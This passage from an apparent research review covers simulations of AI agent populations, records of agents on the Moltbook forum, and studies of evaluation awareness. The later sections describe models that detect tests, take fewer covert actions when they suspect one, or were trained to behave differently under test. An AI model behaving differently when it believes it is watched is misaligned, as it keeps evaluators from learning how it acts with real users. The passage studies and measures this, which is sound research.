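Suppose a model scores 0.7 on reasoning and 0.5 on knowledge. A medical benchmark that weights them 0.2 and 0.8 gives the model 0.54. If the secret version weights them 0.4 and 0.6, the score rises to 0.58, although users get the same model. In the rule-based runs, this reweighting accounted for at least 93% of the effect.

Dave and colleagues also audited their design against the PIMMUR principles. They gave the companies invented names and kept words such as "gaming" out of the prompts. The audit relies mostly on features of the design. Asking the base models to guess the study's purpose, as the PIMMUR team did, would be a stronger test, especially because the company descriptions are patterned on real labs.

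Dave and colleagues acknowledge that much remains unvalidated. They set the benchmarks' weights by hand and estimated what consumers want without checking the estimates against users' stated preferences. Counting only consumers who care most about safety reverses the result for four of the 13 benchmarks. They didn't ask practitioners whether the simulated incentives looked right, and they don't know whether other prompts would change the results. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, which is about as much as these checks can support.

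### Records of deployed agents

Researchers who simulate populations of AI agents have an advantage over Dave and colleagues, because some real populations of AI agents have left records. The largest is on Moltbook, a site like Reddit that opened to AI agents in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyzes over 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents.

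Such records can supply the patterns for pattern-oriented modeling. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) finds that Moltbook's agents mostly broadcast comments rather than hold exchanges, while Reddit's users reply to one another much more. *MoltNet* (2026), which follows 148,000 agents for a month, reports that the agents respond strongly to social rewards but match their declared personas only weakly. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. A simulated forum whose agents seldom reply to one another might be a good model of Moltbook even though it would be a bad model of Reddit.

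The records may also reflect human behavior. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* acknowledges a debate over how many of the accounts are really people, and *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) describes humans as open participants. Owners can also tell their agents what to post. A researcher who doesn't know the agents' instructions and base models can't reproduce their conditions, so a mismatch could come from the simulation or from the records.

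Smaller communities may provide better records. Huxiu reports on a four-week experiment in California in which 239 residents each had a personal agent. The agents suggested 572 meetings, and both people accepted 147 of them (26%). A simulation of such agents could try to predict that rate, which depends on real people's decisions. Even in this experiment, one account posted under two agents' names, so researchers should check identities before counting agents.

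### When agents suspect a test

Records of deployed agents are also useful because these agents have less reason to think they are being tested. Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. For every model, the best classifier gave a random test prompt a higher score than a random prompt from ordinary use more than 70% of the time. This shows that the models represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but not that they act on it.

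Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Other work suggests that models can behave more safely because of what they learned about tests in training, even if they never mention being tested.

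*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize that it was being evaluated.

A little arithmetic shows how far a result could be off. If a share *p* of agents suspect a test, the observed rate of some behavior is

*p* × (rate among agents that suspect) + (1 − *p*) × (rate among the rest).

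Suppose 60% of the agents in a simulation suspect they are being tested and never take bribes, while the rest take them 10% of the time. The overall rate in the simulation is 4%. If no deployed agent suspects a test, the real rate would be 10%, assuming that suspicion caused the difference. Researchers can test that assumption by randomly adding signs of a test to some runs and removing them from others. Comparing suspicious agents with the rest is less reliable, because they may differ in other ways.

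Another option is to change the model's internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, which outside researchers usually lack for commercial models.

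An agent's suspicion that it is being tested may also depend on its persona. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), the character written as wary of exploitation was the most vocal about being tested. Each character answered the questions only once, in one long conversation, so this is only weak evidence, but it is a good reason to measure suspicion separately for each role in a simulated town. Agents can also tell one another what they suspect, so researchers should search the messages between agents as well as each agent's reasoning.
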